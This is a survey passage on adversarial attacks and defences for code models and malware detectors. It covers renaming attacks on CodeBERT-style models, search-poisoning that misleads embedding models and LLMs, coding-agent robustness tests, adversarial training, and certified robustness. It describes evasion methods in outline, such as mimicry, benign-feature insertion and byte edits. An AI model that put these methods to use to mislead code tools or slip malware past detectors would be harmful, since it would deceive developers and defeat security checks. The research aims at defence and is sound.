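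Authorship depends on a program's history, so a few edits don't change who wrote it, but if a second programmer rewrites half of it, there may no longer be a single correct author. A code search result is good if it is useful to the person searching. Renaming a function that writes a file to `load_fast` doesn't make it a good answer to a question about loading data.

### Names that look natural

A variable called `scsqbhj` would look odd to anyone reviewing the code. Early attacks did little to avoid such names. In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) renamed variables using Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random search that favours helpful changes but sometimes accepts unhelpful ones, so it is less likely to get stuck. They tested the attack on models that classify programs by function.

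In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues argued that new names should also look natural to people. Their black-box attack, ALERT, generates natural-looking substitutes for each name. It tries them with a fast heuristic search first, then with a slower genetic algorithm if that fails. They adapted CodeBERT, a language model trained on code and text, to three tasks and then attacked it. They reported that the attack's average success rate was 54% on vulnerability prediction, 36% on author identification and 28% on clone detection. Participants in a user study judged that the substitutes looked natural.

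Researchers can also measure naturalness automatically. *CodeBERT-nt* (Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) hides one token of a program at a time and checks how well CodeBERT predicts it. Code counts as more natural when its tokens are easier to predict. The paper uses this score to rank lines by how likely they are to contain bugs, but the score could also flag a name like `scsqbhj`.

A detector that looks for unusual names would be less likely to flag `count`, one of the most common variable names. A natural name helps the attacker get past a reviewer but is also more likely to change what a person thinks the code is for. Asking people whether the code looks natural therefore doesn't show whether the correct answer has stayed the same. The two questions need separate studies, at least for tasks such as naming.

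### Can a model rely less on names?

Unusual variable names can help a defender detect a renaming attack. Yefet and colleagues tested a filter that finds the variable whose embedding is furthest from the average of the other names and hides it if the distance is too large. This cut the success rate of untargeted renaming from 94% to 26%. On ordinary functions that the original model had named correctly, the filter lowered the F1 score from 100 to 98. The attacker in this test did not know about the filter. One who did could choose names closer to the others and might succeed more often.

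Yefet and colleagues retrained code2vec with all variable names hidden, which made it immune to both renaming and added declarations but lowered its F1 score to 90. Variable names help the model on unmodified code, so it learns to depend on them.

*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) describes a method that represents a program as a graph, finds the links that matter for the model's predictions and deletes the rest. It then trains the model on adversarial examples and repeats both steps until the graph stops shrinking. For instance, a model that predicts a variable's type might need only the line `count = 0`. If its input leaves out the rest of the program, edits there cannot affect its prediction. A smaller graph also makes it easier to prove that a prediction is robust. The model may also decline to answer, and the examples it declines go into the next round of training.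 Declining avoids mistakes but doesn't help the user, so the share of unanswered cases matters as much as the error rate.

### Imitating another programmer

Quiring and colleagues attacked two methods that identify a program's author from coding style. One is a random forest that uses words and syntax trees, and the other is an LSTM that uses only words. The test data were 1,632 C++ files by 204 people who had solved the same eight problems in a programming contest. Because everyone solved the same problems, the methods had to recognise style rather than subject matter.

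The attack can make 36 kinds of edit, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops or replacing the output command `cout` with `printf`. The attacker can see the classifier's scores but not how it works. A single edit often leaves the score unchanged, so the attack uses the Monte Carlo tree search mentioned earlier to try sequences of up to five edits before choosing the next one.

| Method | Accuracy before the attack | Untargeted success | Imitation, with two samples of the target's code | Imitation, without samples |
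|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90% | 99% | 77% | 71% |
| LSTM | 88% | 99% | 81% | 69% |

The imitation tests used 20 of the programmers. An attacker who couldn't query the random forest and relied on a surrogate still succeeded 52% of the time. Most untargeted attacks added, changed or removed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Yet for most files, these edits changed about half of the random forest's features.

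Quiring and colleagues ran every altered program on the contest's test data and found that the output had not changed. However, one edit replaces a flexible text variable with one that holds 1,000 characters, so the program could fail on longer text.

They also tested whether people could spot the changes. They gave 15 students and professional computer scientists three original files each for reference and six more to judge. The participants knew that three of the six were modified. They judged 60% of the files correctly, when guessing would give 50%. With so few participants, the true average could plausibly be between about 48% and 72%. The result supports the claim that the edits are hard to notice, but people may still do considerably better than chance. The study did not test whether an expert who knows the target's style would believe the imitation.

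### Changing structure and names together

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, use a language model to suggest the edits. Their attack, STRIKE, inserts harmless lines, rewrites control structures and reorders independent statements, in that order. It keeps the version that does the target model's performance the most damage, and then renames variables and functions if the attack has not yet succeeded. The table shows average success rates against CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, three fairly small models:

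| Task | STRIKE | Best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 35.5% | 24.6% (CODA) |
| Vulnerability detection | 98.5% | 93.3% (CODA) |
| Code summaries | 73.5% | 48.4% (ALERT) |

The 98.5% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the models were only 64–65% accurate on the vulnerability data before the attack. Their correct answers may have depended on weak clues that almost any edit could disturb. On clone detection, where accuracy was 96–97%, the attack succeeded far less often.

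The figure for summaries depends on a crude measure. An attack counts as successful if the new summary shares no four-word sequence with a reference summary. If the reference is "returns the largest number in a list" and the model now writes "finds the maximum value of an array", the attack counts as successful even though the new summary is just as good.

The language model can also make mistakes when it rewrites code. Duan and colleagues checked the syntax of every altered program, but ran only those from the vulnerability data, because most of the other examples are fragments that cannot run alone. Some successful attacks on the other two tasks may therefore have changed what the code does. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not prove that the altered programs behave the same as the originals.

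### Misleading code search

A code search engine typically turns the query and every piece of code into vectors, then ranks the code by how similar its vector is to the query's. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, rename variables and functions in irrelevant code to move it up the ranking. They replace a token $t$ with the token $t'$ that maximises

$$(e_{t'}-e_t)^\top\sum_{i\in P}g_i\;+\;\alpha\,\max_{q\in Q}e_q^\top e_{t'}$$

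The first part estimates how much the similarity would rise, where $P$ is the set of places where the token occurs in a given name and $g_i$ is the gradient at place $i$. Yefet and colleagues used the same kind of estimate. The second part rewards resemblance to a word in the query $Q$, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The attack also preserves naming style, such as underscores between words. In one example, for the query "fastest way to load data", it renamed the function `write_fits` to `load_fast`.

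Wang and colleagues computed the changes on a small model, CodeT5+, and tested them on others. In 10,000 pairs of queries and Python code, the changes raised the similarity between query and code about 99% of the time on Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model. Yefet and colleagues had found little sign of transfer between models. Wang's changes may transfer better because they put the query's words into the code, which is likely to work on any model that responds to matching words. On another model, Nomic-embed-code, the average rise in similarity fell only from 0.39 to 0.35 without the gradient, but fell to 0.23 without the reward for query words.

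The attack's effect on search results depends heavily on the test. The measure here, mean reciprocal rank, gives 100 points if the correct code comes first, 50 if it is second, 33 if it is third, and so on. In the first test, each query had its own pool of code, and the attack altered 10% of the irrelevant pieces to match that query. In the second, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 pieces, including one altered piece for each query.

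| Model | Separate pools | Shared collection |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (surrogate) | 74.1 → 1.8 | 79.0 → 40.8 |
| OASIS | 80.6 → 6.0 | 78.9 → 67.0 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.0 → 6.0 | 81.2 → 66.8 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 87.1 → 9.5 | – |

In the first test, many altered pieces of code compete for the top places on the same query, while in the second there is usually only one serious competitor. Nomic-embed-code's drop of 14.4 points would result from about six of the 20 correct answers falling from first place to second. For OASIS and Nomic-embed-code, the correct code still appeared in the top five results as often as before. The second test is closer to a real search engine, where an attacker would have to add many pieces of code for each query to get the larger effect. But the first result matters a great deal if a program uses it automatically.

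Wang and colleagues also asked two general language models to find the function that matched a description, after altering two of the wrong candidates. Accuracy fell by 14 to 22 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and by 15 to 20 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, depending on the programming language. When the attack did not account for naming style, the drop was 2 to 6 points for both. Style barely affected the embedding models' similarity scores, so natural names seem to matter more when a language model reads the code directly.

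Retraining CodeT5+ gave limited protection. Training only on altered code made the attack much weaker, but the share of queries with the correct answer in the top five fell from 88% to 43%. Training on a mix of altered and ordinary code preserved search quality and blocked most of the effect of attacks computed before retraining. But when Wang and colleagues computed new attacks on the retrained model, they raised the similarity by 0.35 on average, nearly as much as the 0.40 before retraining.

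### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it search files, edit code and run tests. An agent can therefore check its conclusions, unlike a model that reads one function and gives one answer. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could still fix bugs after the surrounding code was rewritten without changing its behaviour.

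The study used 54 real software issues from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which use tests to decide whether a repair works. The four models were Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each ran in two scaffolds, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode, which gave 16 configurations across the two benchmarks. Agents do not always produce the same result, so a single failure on altered code might be due to chance. Each agent therefore tried every issue 20 times in the original code and once in each of 20 altered versions.

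Each version used three kinds of edit, chosen at random from 14. To check the edits, Mahmud and colleagues applied each kind separately to three projects with about 43,000 tests between them, and no test result changed. They did not repeat this check for every combination of edits.

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the fall was statistically significant in six. If the edits had no effect, chance would produce about one significant difference among 16. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, but three issues accounted for about two thirds of it. No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent but 5.5 with OpenCode.

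Even when agents fixed the bug in both versions, the edits raised the average cost on SWE-bench Verified by 4% to 23%, depending on the configuration. One reason may be that some edits insert unused code containing words from the bug description, so an agent that searches for those words finds the unused code as well as the real code. This would slow down a human programmer too, so the extra cost does not necessarily mean that the agent misunderstood the program.

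Some agents noticed the edits. In one run, the agent found them in the project's change history and undid them before fixing the bug. This happened often when there were many decoys, so Mahmud and colleagues limited their number. Because the edits were random, the results are weak evidence of how agents would handle edits chosen to mislead them. Edits chosen that way could do more damage, but testing each candidate would require at least one full run of the agent.

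## Does training on adversarial programs make detectors robust?

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues' version for images trains the model against the most damaging permitted change. For a program $z$ with label $y$, the inner search for that change has to run over edits:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{T}\in\mathcal{T},\ \mathbf{T}(z)\models\Gamma}L\big(\theta,\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)),y\big)\Big]$$

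As before, $\mathbf{T}$ is a sequence of edits, $\Gamma$ the conditions for a valid attack, $\varphi$ the feature mapping and $L$ the loss.

Training the toy detector on adversarial apps can help it catch altered malware, but it can also cause false alarms. The malicious app scored −0.3 and passed as benign after the attacker added a camera screen, an advertising library, a map library and network permission. Suppose training on such apps shrinks the weights of the camera screen and the advertising library from −0.9 to −0.3 each. The altered app now scores 0.9, so the detector catches it. But a harmless messaging app with SMS permission, network permission, a camera screen and an advertising library goes from −0.7 to 0.5, so the detector flags it too.

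The inner search takes a few gradient steps for images, but gradient steps are not enough for programs, and building and checking real variants is slow. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference for Windows malware. Altering a feature vector with projected gradient descent (PGD) took 0.002 seconds on average, while AIMED, which edits the file and runs each variant in a sandbox, took 45 seconds. Producing 100,000 examples one after another would take about three minutes with PGD and 52 days with AIMED.

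Training on altered vectors avoids having to build programs. Grosse and colleagues tried this in 2016 with 20, 100 or 250 altered malware vectors. Some of their networks became harder to fool, but using more altered vectors could undo the gain, and the attack then succeeded up to 79% of the time. Other defences did not look better. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences and found that all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

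### Do altered vectors protect against altered programs?

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the shortcut on three kinds of data. For each, they hardened one model with an attack that takes little compute but does not enforce the domain's rules, and another with a realistic attack. They then tested both models against the realistic attack.

For text, the cheap attack misspells words and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. For network traffic, the task was to detect botnets, which are groups of infected computers under one attacker's control. PGD changed the traffic features freely, while an attack called FENCE kept related features consistent, such as the number of packets and the number of bytes. For Windows malware, the attacks were PGD and AIMED. The table shows the share of realistically altered inputs that each model classified correctly:

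| Data | No hardening | Hardened with the cheap attack | Hardened with the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

Training on quickly generated examples worked perfectly for the botnet detector, partly for text and hardly at all for malware. Generating four times as many of these examples did not help with text or malware. Training on examples from MoEvA2, a slower attack that changes feature vectors while respecting some known dependencies between the features of Windows files, did not help with malware either.

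Hardening had little effect on accuracy on unaltered malware data. Accuracy stayed at 90.6% after training on PGD's vectors and rose to 91.2% after training on AIMED's files. On the tweets, it fell from 81% to 77% after training on the attack that needs less computation and to 78% after training on the realistic one.

The 100% botnet result was measured only on botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged all traffic would score the same. On another botnet dataset, the hardened detector also reached 100% but was poor at ranking botnet traffic above normal traffic (it scored 63.5, where guessing gives 50).

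To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the attacks made to the same input. If the cheap attack changes a vector by $\delta_c$ and the realistic one by $\delta_r$, the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\delta_c\cdot\delta_r}{\|\delta_c\|\,\|\delta_r\|}$$

is 1 when both changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, about 0.9 for text and only 0.39 for malware. In the Neris data, both botnet attacks also relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The malware attacks differed in size too. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the length of each change by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the class that the attacker wanted. AIMED's changes averaged 42 times that distance and PGD's 0.02 times. Training on PGD's vectors therefore taught the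 model about tiny changes, and AIMED made huge ones.

One kind of low-compute training failed here, and the experiment's design made it especially hard for PGD to help. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no useful gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed PGD's changes on a separate neural network. MoEvA2 does not need a gradient, but it changed only the byte-frequency features.

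The 95% for training on real files is also limited because the same attack, AIMED, was used for both training and testing. AIMED changed the same 266 features in every file, so the retrained forest may partly have learned to recognise its traces. For text, training on TextFooler also protected against a second synonym attack, but the malware experiment had no second realistic attack to test whether the same holds there.

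### Training on real executables

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained MalConv on files whose bytes they had rewritten using several attacks. Some edits changed instructions in place or moved code, as in their 2021 attack, and others added bytes to the end of the file, as in Kreuk and colleagues' attack.

Adversarial training at first looked too slow to be practical. Rewriting instructions in place had taken 4,424 seconds per file, and one pass through the training data needed 55,000 batches with four altered files each, so a pass would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues stopped each attack after at most ten rounds instead of 200, removed unnecessary computation and ran over 140 attacks in parallel. These changes cut a pass to between one and ten days. Half of every batch was unaltered files, so that the network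 would keep learning from those too.

They then attacked the trained networks for up to 200 rounds, using 100 malicious files that the networks had not seen. The attacker knew each network completely. The table shows the attack success rate when the same type of edit appeared in training and in the test:

| Type of edit | Original network | Trained on random edits | Trained on edits chosen by the attack (best result) |
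|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 78% | 5% |
| Changing instructions in place | 26% | 26% | 6% |
| Adding bytes at the end | 84% | 79% | 30% |

Random edits did little, even though they were valid and of the right type. The edits that helped were the ones the attack had chosen to fool the current network. The 5% came from only 100 test files, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%.

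How much adversarial training reduced detection of unaltered malware depended on the attack used in training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the original network detected 96% of unaltered malware, and networks trained on moved code detected about 95%. When the training included files with large numbers of added bytes, detection fell to 17%, and attacks that added bytes succeeded more often than before. They did so because a network that separates malware from benign files poorly needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which makes it easier for an attacker to get malware under the threshold. Training only on small additions avoided this and also gave some protection against larger ones.

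Adversarial training still compares well with a simpler defence that hides a random quarter of a file's executable bytes before classifying it. Hiding these bytes cut the success of attacks that move code from 86% to 65%, but it also cut detection of unaltered malware from 96% to 56%.

Lucas and colleagues also tried their own shortcut, called Greedy. It finds the bytes that most influence the verdict and replaces them with the most misleading values, whether or not the file still runs. Training on these files gave some protection against all three attacks, unlike training on the altered vectors in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment. This is probably because Greedy's changes resemble those of real attacks, which also fill space with misleading values when they move code or add bytes. In the abstract of a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours,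 not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe Greedy as promising but far less effective, so they set out to make training faster.

Training on one type of edit gave some robustness to other types, reducing their success by up to 65%. A network trained on all three attacks resisted each nearly as well as the best specialised network. However, all the attacks were already known, and they work only on unpacked 32-bit programs.

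### Learning which changes to make

Detectors that read sandbox reports pose another problem, because a report can contain hundreds of thousands of words and numbers, and a gradient step on them rarely describes anything a program could do. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened such a detector, based on the design of a well-known commercial anti-virus product. Their method, AutoRobust, uses a reinforcement learning agent that applies changes to the report, one at a time, until the detector labels the malware benign. The agent chooses from a fixed list of changes that an attacker could cause by editing the compiled malware without damaging its function. The detector then trains on the reports it mislabeled, and the search starts again against the new version.

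The attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0% after several rounds. As with AIMED, the training and the test used the same kinds of change, so the result does not cover attackers who find a different kind.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues accept this limit and argue that defenders should therefore choose the list carefully. Earlier research had found that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to attacks it wasn't trained on. They therefore recommend training on every change a realistic attacker could make, and possibly on nothing else. This approach suits a defender who can list the attacker's options, which is easier for a particular editing tool than for malware authors in general.

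It is still unclear which factors make adversarial training work. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue that its effectiveness against real malware is poorly understood because studies examine one factor at a time, such as how realistic the adversarial examples are or how confidently the model misjudges them. The experiments above don't resolve this either, because AIMED's files were more realistic than PGD's vectors but also involved much larger changes, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of realism from that of the size of the changes.

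### Recognising altered apps

A defender can also add a second model that checks for signs of tampering. PAD, the defence that Li and colleagues built for Android, combines a malware detector $f$ with an adversary detector $g$, which gives a high score to apps that look unlike the training data. PAD accepts the verdict of $f$ unless $f$ labels an app benign and the score from $g$ is above a threshold. In that case, PAD returns "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis. Some ordinary apps will also get this result, which creates extra work.

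Such a defence is easy to overrate if the test attacker does not know about $g$. Li and colleagues call these attacks oblivious and tested 13 of them. They also tested 18 adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about both models and tries to fool them together. One way to do this is to look for a permitted vector $x'$ that maximises

$$F(x')-\lambda\,g(x')$$

where $F$ is the malware detector's loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding suspicion.

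PAD uses the same expression for training, and Li and colleagues designed $g$ to make the search easier. The loss $F$ can have many peaks, and a gradient search may stop at a low one. The function $g$ is convex, so it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. Subtracting enough of it from a smooth $F$ leaves a function with a single peak. In one dimension, if the second derivative of $F$ is never above 2 and $g(x)=x^2$, any $\lambda$ above 1 makes the second derivative of the whole expression negative everywhere. The search can then find the worst case within the model's assumptions, although it still has to round the result to zeros and ones.

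PAD trains on vectors altered by a combination of several gradient attacks. On DREBIN's data it kept at least 81% accuracy under 30 attacks, and on a second dataset at least 83% under 27. The training lowered accuracy by less than 2.2 percentage points when there was no attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues' PGD made tiny changes, while PAD's attacks can add and remove many features at once, as attacks on real apps do. This difference may explain why training on altered vectors worked for PAD but failed against AIMED. Li and colleagues report that PAD withstood realistic altered apps about as well as Microsoft's scanner and better than Symantec's, but less well than those of Avira and ESET. The attacker knew PAD's features but not those of the commercial scanners, which puts PAD at a disadvantage in this comparison.

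One simple attack, mimicry, did break PAD. The attacker makes malware resemble a benign app as closely as possible, repeats this with other benign apps and keeps whichever version gets past the detector. The attacker needs to query the detector but does not need its gradient. PAD failed when the attacker could imitate 30 different benign apps on DREBIN's data, or 10 on the other dataset. This makes sense because PAD looks for unusual apps, and successful mimicry makes malware look ordinary.

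### Cleaning altered apps

*MalPurifier* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tries to undo the attack instead. It places a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct clean data from damaged data, between the feature mapping and the detector. The autoencoder takes the app's feature vector and returns a version that should be close to the original. The detector does not need retraining.

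In the toy example, a purifier that removed the added camera screen would raise the altered malware's original score from −0.3 to 0.6, so the detector would catch it. But removing the screen from the harmless messaging app would raise its score from −0.7 to 0.2 and cause a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues address this by also training the purifier on benign apps with added noise, so that it learns to preserve their important features. The malware training examples range from unaltered vectors to vectors with the most damaging changes the attack can find. The training loss measures both how well the purifier restores the original vector and whether the detector then classifies the result correctly.

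MalPurifier reports an accuracy above 90.9% under each of 37 attacks. Its threat model covers attackers who know nothing about the purifier or the detector, attackers who know only the detector, and adaptive attackers who know both and follow the gradient through both together. Adaptive attackers matter most, because a purifier that works only while it is secret gives no lasting protection. MalPurifier's figures are not directly comparable with PAD's, since the two papers used different sets of attacks and only PAD can decline to classify an app.

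### Does robustness survive updates?

Vendors have to update a detector as malware changes, and updating could undo the hardening. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* using AdvDA, a Windows detector that adapts to new malware with only a few labels. AdvDA turns each file into an image and passes it to a neural network. Every month, it trains on a fixed set of malware from March to May 2024 and on 500 newly labelled files. It also learns to represent old and new files in similar ways, so that what it learned from the old ones remains useful. The researchers tested each version on malware from the following month, over five monthly updates.

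The study used two attacks. PGD changes every pixel of the image slightly, which need not correspond to any working program. MalGuise edits the file itself. It redirects function calls through new code that makes the original call and otherwise does nothing, and it uses the detector's score to choose which calls to redirect. The table gives averages over the five updates and three false-positive rates, from 0.5% to 2%:

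| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 13% | 70% | 0.2 |
| PGD on old and new files | 12% | 10% | 58% | 0.9 |
| MalGuise on new malware only | 100% | 5% | 70% | 0.8 |
| MalGuise on old and new malware | 100% | 3% | 31% | 18.4 |

Here PGD could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, in both training and testing. Changes of up to 2 steps fooled a detector trained on changes of that size only 3% of the time, but changes of up to 8 steps fooled it 76% of the time.

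Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. After PGD training, MalGuise's success rate, averaged over the updates, ranged from 10% to 15% across six versions, compared with 13% for the original, and it varied a lot between months. The failure of MalGuise training to stop PGD matters less in practice, because an attacker cannot send a vendor an altered image instead of a program. MalGuise started with a success rate of only 13% against AdvDA, but it would probably do better against other detectors, since it fooled MalConv more than 90% of the time. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that AdvDA's image network mostly ignores small local changes.

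The last row of the table shows how hardening can ruin a detector. In this version's training data, altered files replaced the old malware, leaving few unaltered examples of it. Lucas and colleagues kept unaltered files in every batch, which may be why most of their networks lost so little.

All these success rates probably understate the danger, because they come from attacks on the malware that was easiest to detect. To compare the detectors fairly, Li, Akil and Bertino attacked only files that all nine versions in the study had detected, including the version that found just 31% of the malware. This left between 54 and 541 files per test.

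Robustness lasted into the following month when every update included hardening, but the experiment does not test whether a detector hardened once would stay robust through ordinary updates. Repeating the work with MalGuise on new malware took about 45 minutes a month, so time is not a serious obstacle for this detector. The vendor would still need to know which attack to prepare for. Li, Akil and Bertino propose running separately hardened detectors side by side and flagging a file if any of them does. An attacker would then have to fool them all, but false alarms would also add up, and two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of benign files could together flag up to 2%.

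## Can robustness be guaranteed for software?

Adversarial training prepares a detector for attacks like those in its training data, but a new kind of attack may still succeed. Certified robustness aims to rule out every attack of a stated kind, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, define a certificate for an input $x$ as a guarantee that the classifier $f$ gives the same answer throughout a neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(x)$:

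$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for all }x'\in\mathcal{N}(x)$$

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer will stay the same under certain changes to the input, but not that the answer is correct. A detector that labels every file as malware could be certified against any change to any file. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate covers changes up to a given size.

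For images, the neighbourhood usually contains every image within a small distance of the original. Huang and colleagues mention a method that certified correct answers for 71% of ImageNet test images against changes of $L_2$ size up to 127/255. In a 10,000-pixel image, an attacker could reach this limit by changing one pixel by half the range from black to white, or every pixel by just over one of the 255 brightness steps.

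Such a certificate is of little use for a program because it relies on a distance that is undefined between files of different lengths, so it does not cover attacks that insert anything. A certificate for software needs a neighbourhood that matches the edits attackers make. The two main kinds of neighbourhood allow either unlimited additions and no other edits, or edits of any kind as long as they are small.

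### Detectors whose score can only rise

Most of the attacks on Android apps and many of those on Windows files add benign material to outweigh the malicious part. They would all fail against a monotone classifier, in which an added feature can raise the malware score or leave it unchanged but never lower it. If $x\le x'$ means that every feature is at least as large in $x'$ as in $x$, the condition is

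$$x\le x'\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)\le f(x')$$

The proof takes one line. Suppose a detector catches a malicious program $z$, so its score is above the threshold $t$, and an edit $\mathbf{T}$ only adds features. Then

$$f\big(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))\big)\ \ge\ f\big(\varphi(z)\big)\ >\ t$$

and the detector also catches the edited program. The attacker may know every weight and add as much as they like. Side-effect features don't help either, since they are additions too.

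A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative. This guarantees that adding code can't lower the detector's score only if adding code also never lowers a feature's value. DREBIN's binary features meet this condition. MaMaDroid's features are shares of calls, which can fall when calls are added, so a monotone classifier that used them would not have this guarantee.

### The cost in accuracy

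A monotone detector cannot use benign features as evidence that a program is harmless. If the toy detector's two negative weights were raised to zero, the harmless messaging app would score 1.1 and cause a false alarm. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes two early attempts to build monotone detectors, both from 2018. Incer and colleagues trained monotone decision trees on Windows executables and reported that the detection rate fell by about 13%. Fleshman and colleagues removed negative weights from linear models and neural networks, which stopped all evasions of the linear models and nearly all evasions of the neural network.

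Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, warn that a non-negative network loses the guarantee if it ends in a softmax, which converts separate scores for "malware" and "benign" into probabilities. Suppose a feature adds 0.2 to the malware score and 0.7 to the benign score. Both weights are positive, yet the feature makes the file look more benign. Gibert and colleagues say that a non-negative MalConv supplied for a public competition had this fault, and that they could not replicate the original results.

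Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of accuracy with a detector called MalSets. It uses multiple-instance learning, which treats an app as a bag of items and labels the bag malicious if at least one item is. The items are DREBIN's text strings. A language model turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small neural network converts that list into 200 non-negative values, called channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the largest value from any string. The final score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights.

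Suppose there are two channels, with weights 2 and 1, and an app's largest values are 0.8 and 0.1. The score is 1.7. If an attacker adds a string with values 0.3 and 0.4, the maxima become 0.8 and 0.4, and the score rises to 2.0. A new string can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so the score cannot fall. Only the final layer needs a constraint, so the network that processes each string can still learn complicated patterns.

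MalSets can also process strings that were absent from its training data. In the test data, 85% of the distinct strings from later years had never appeared in the training year, and a detector with a fixed list of features cannot use them. Using more features is especially important for monotone detectors, because they cannot flag malware without also flagging any benign app that contains all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware with the usual 10,000 features but only 3% when the detector uses every string.

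They trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives F1 scores without any attack:

| Design | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network on DREBIN's features | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

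MalSets is much better than the other monotone detectors and slightly better than the ordinary neural network on DREBIN's features. The claim that it loses the least performance in exchange for security depends on how one measures the loss. Monotonicity lowered the F1 score of MalSets by about 20% and that of the linear model by about 23%, but in points MalSets lost more, 9.7 against 6.9. MalSets scores higher largely because its F1 score was already higher without the monotonicity constraint.

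Whether the guarantee is worth a loss of 9.7 points depends on how often attacks occur. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app by transplanting benign code, and the monthly updates included the altered apps. The ordinary version of MalSets fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the apps from being chosen for labelling. The monotone version stayed at 38.4 in both cases. Monotonicity therefore raised the score by 1.7 or 8.1 points when all malware was adversarial, which is less than the 9.7 points it took away when there were no attacks.

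### Removing and hiding features

The proof does not apply if the attacker can remove or hide a feature. Malware can drop a permission it doesn't need, replace a suspicious call with another that has the same effect, or encrypt part of its code and decrypt it while running. For example, hiding FakeInstaller's two calls that send text messages would lower the total of its five largest contributions to DREBIN's score from 3.55 to 1.91, even though the app would still send the messages.

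Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model, though they acknowledge that both are feasible. A monotone detector could give weight to signs of encryption, but this would cause more false alarms. Removal is riskier for the attacker than addition, but packers already automate much of it.

### Deleting bytes at random

Huang and colleagues' RS-Del method covers removal and replacement as well as addition, but only for small edits. It is a form of randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. RS-Del makes each copy by independently deleting each byte of the file with probability $p$. A version of MalConv trained on such copies classifies them.

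Let $\mu$ be the probability that a random copy of a malicious file looks malicious, and suppose an attacker replaces $r$ of the file's bytes. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all $r$ positions, and what remains is identical for the original and the altered file. The attack can affect only the other copies, which make up a share $1-p^r$ of the total. Even if all of those looked malicious before the attack and benign afterwards, the new probability $\mu'$ would satisfy

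$$\mu'\ \ge\ \mu-(1-p^r)$$

The verdict is safe while the right-hand side is at least one half. Solving for $r$ gives the largest number of edits that the certificate covers:

$$r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(3/2-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced bytes. The edit distance between two files is the smallest number of such edits that turns one into the other. If the deletion rate $p$ is 99.5% and 95% of the copies look malicious, the certificate covers 119 edits. If every copy looks malicious, it covers 138, the maximum at this deletion rate.

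The table shows their results on one of two datasets of Windows programs:

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
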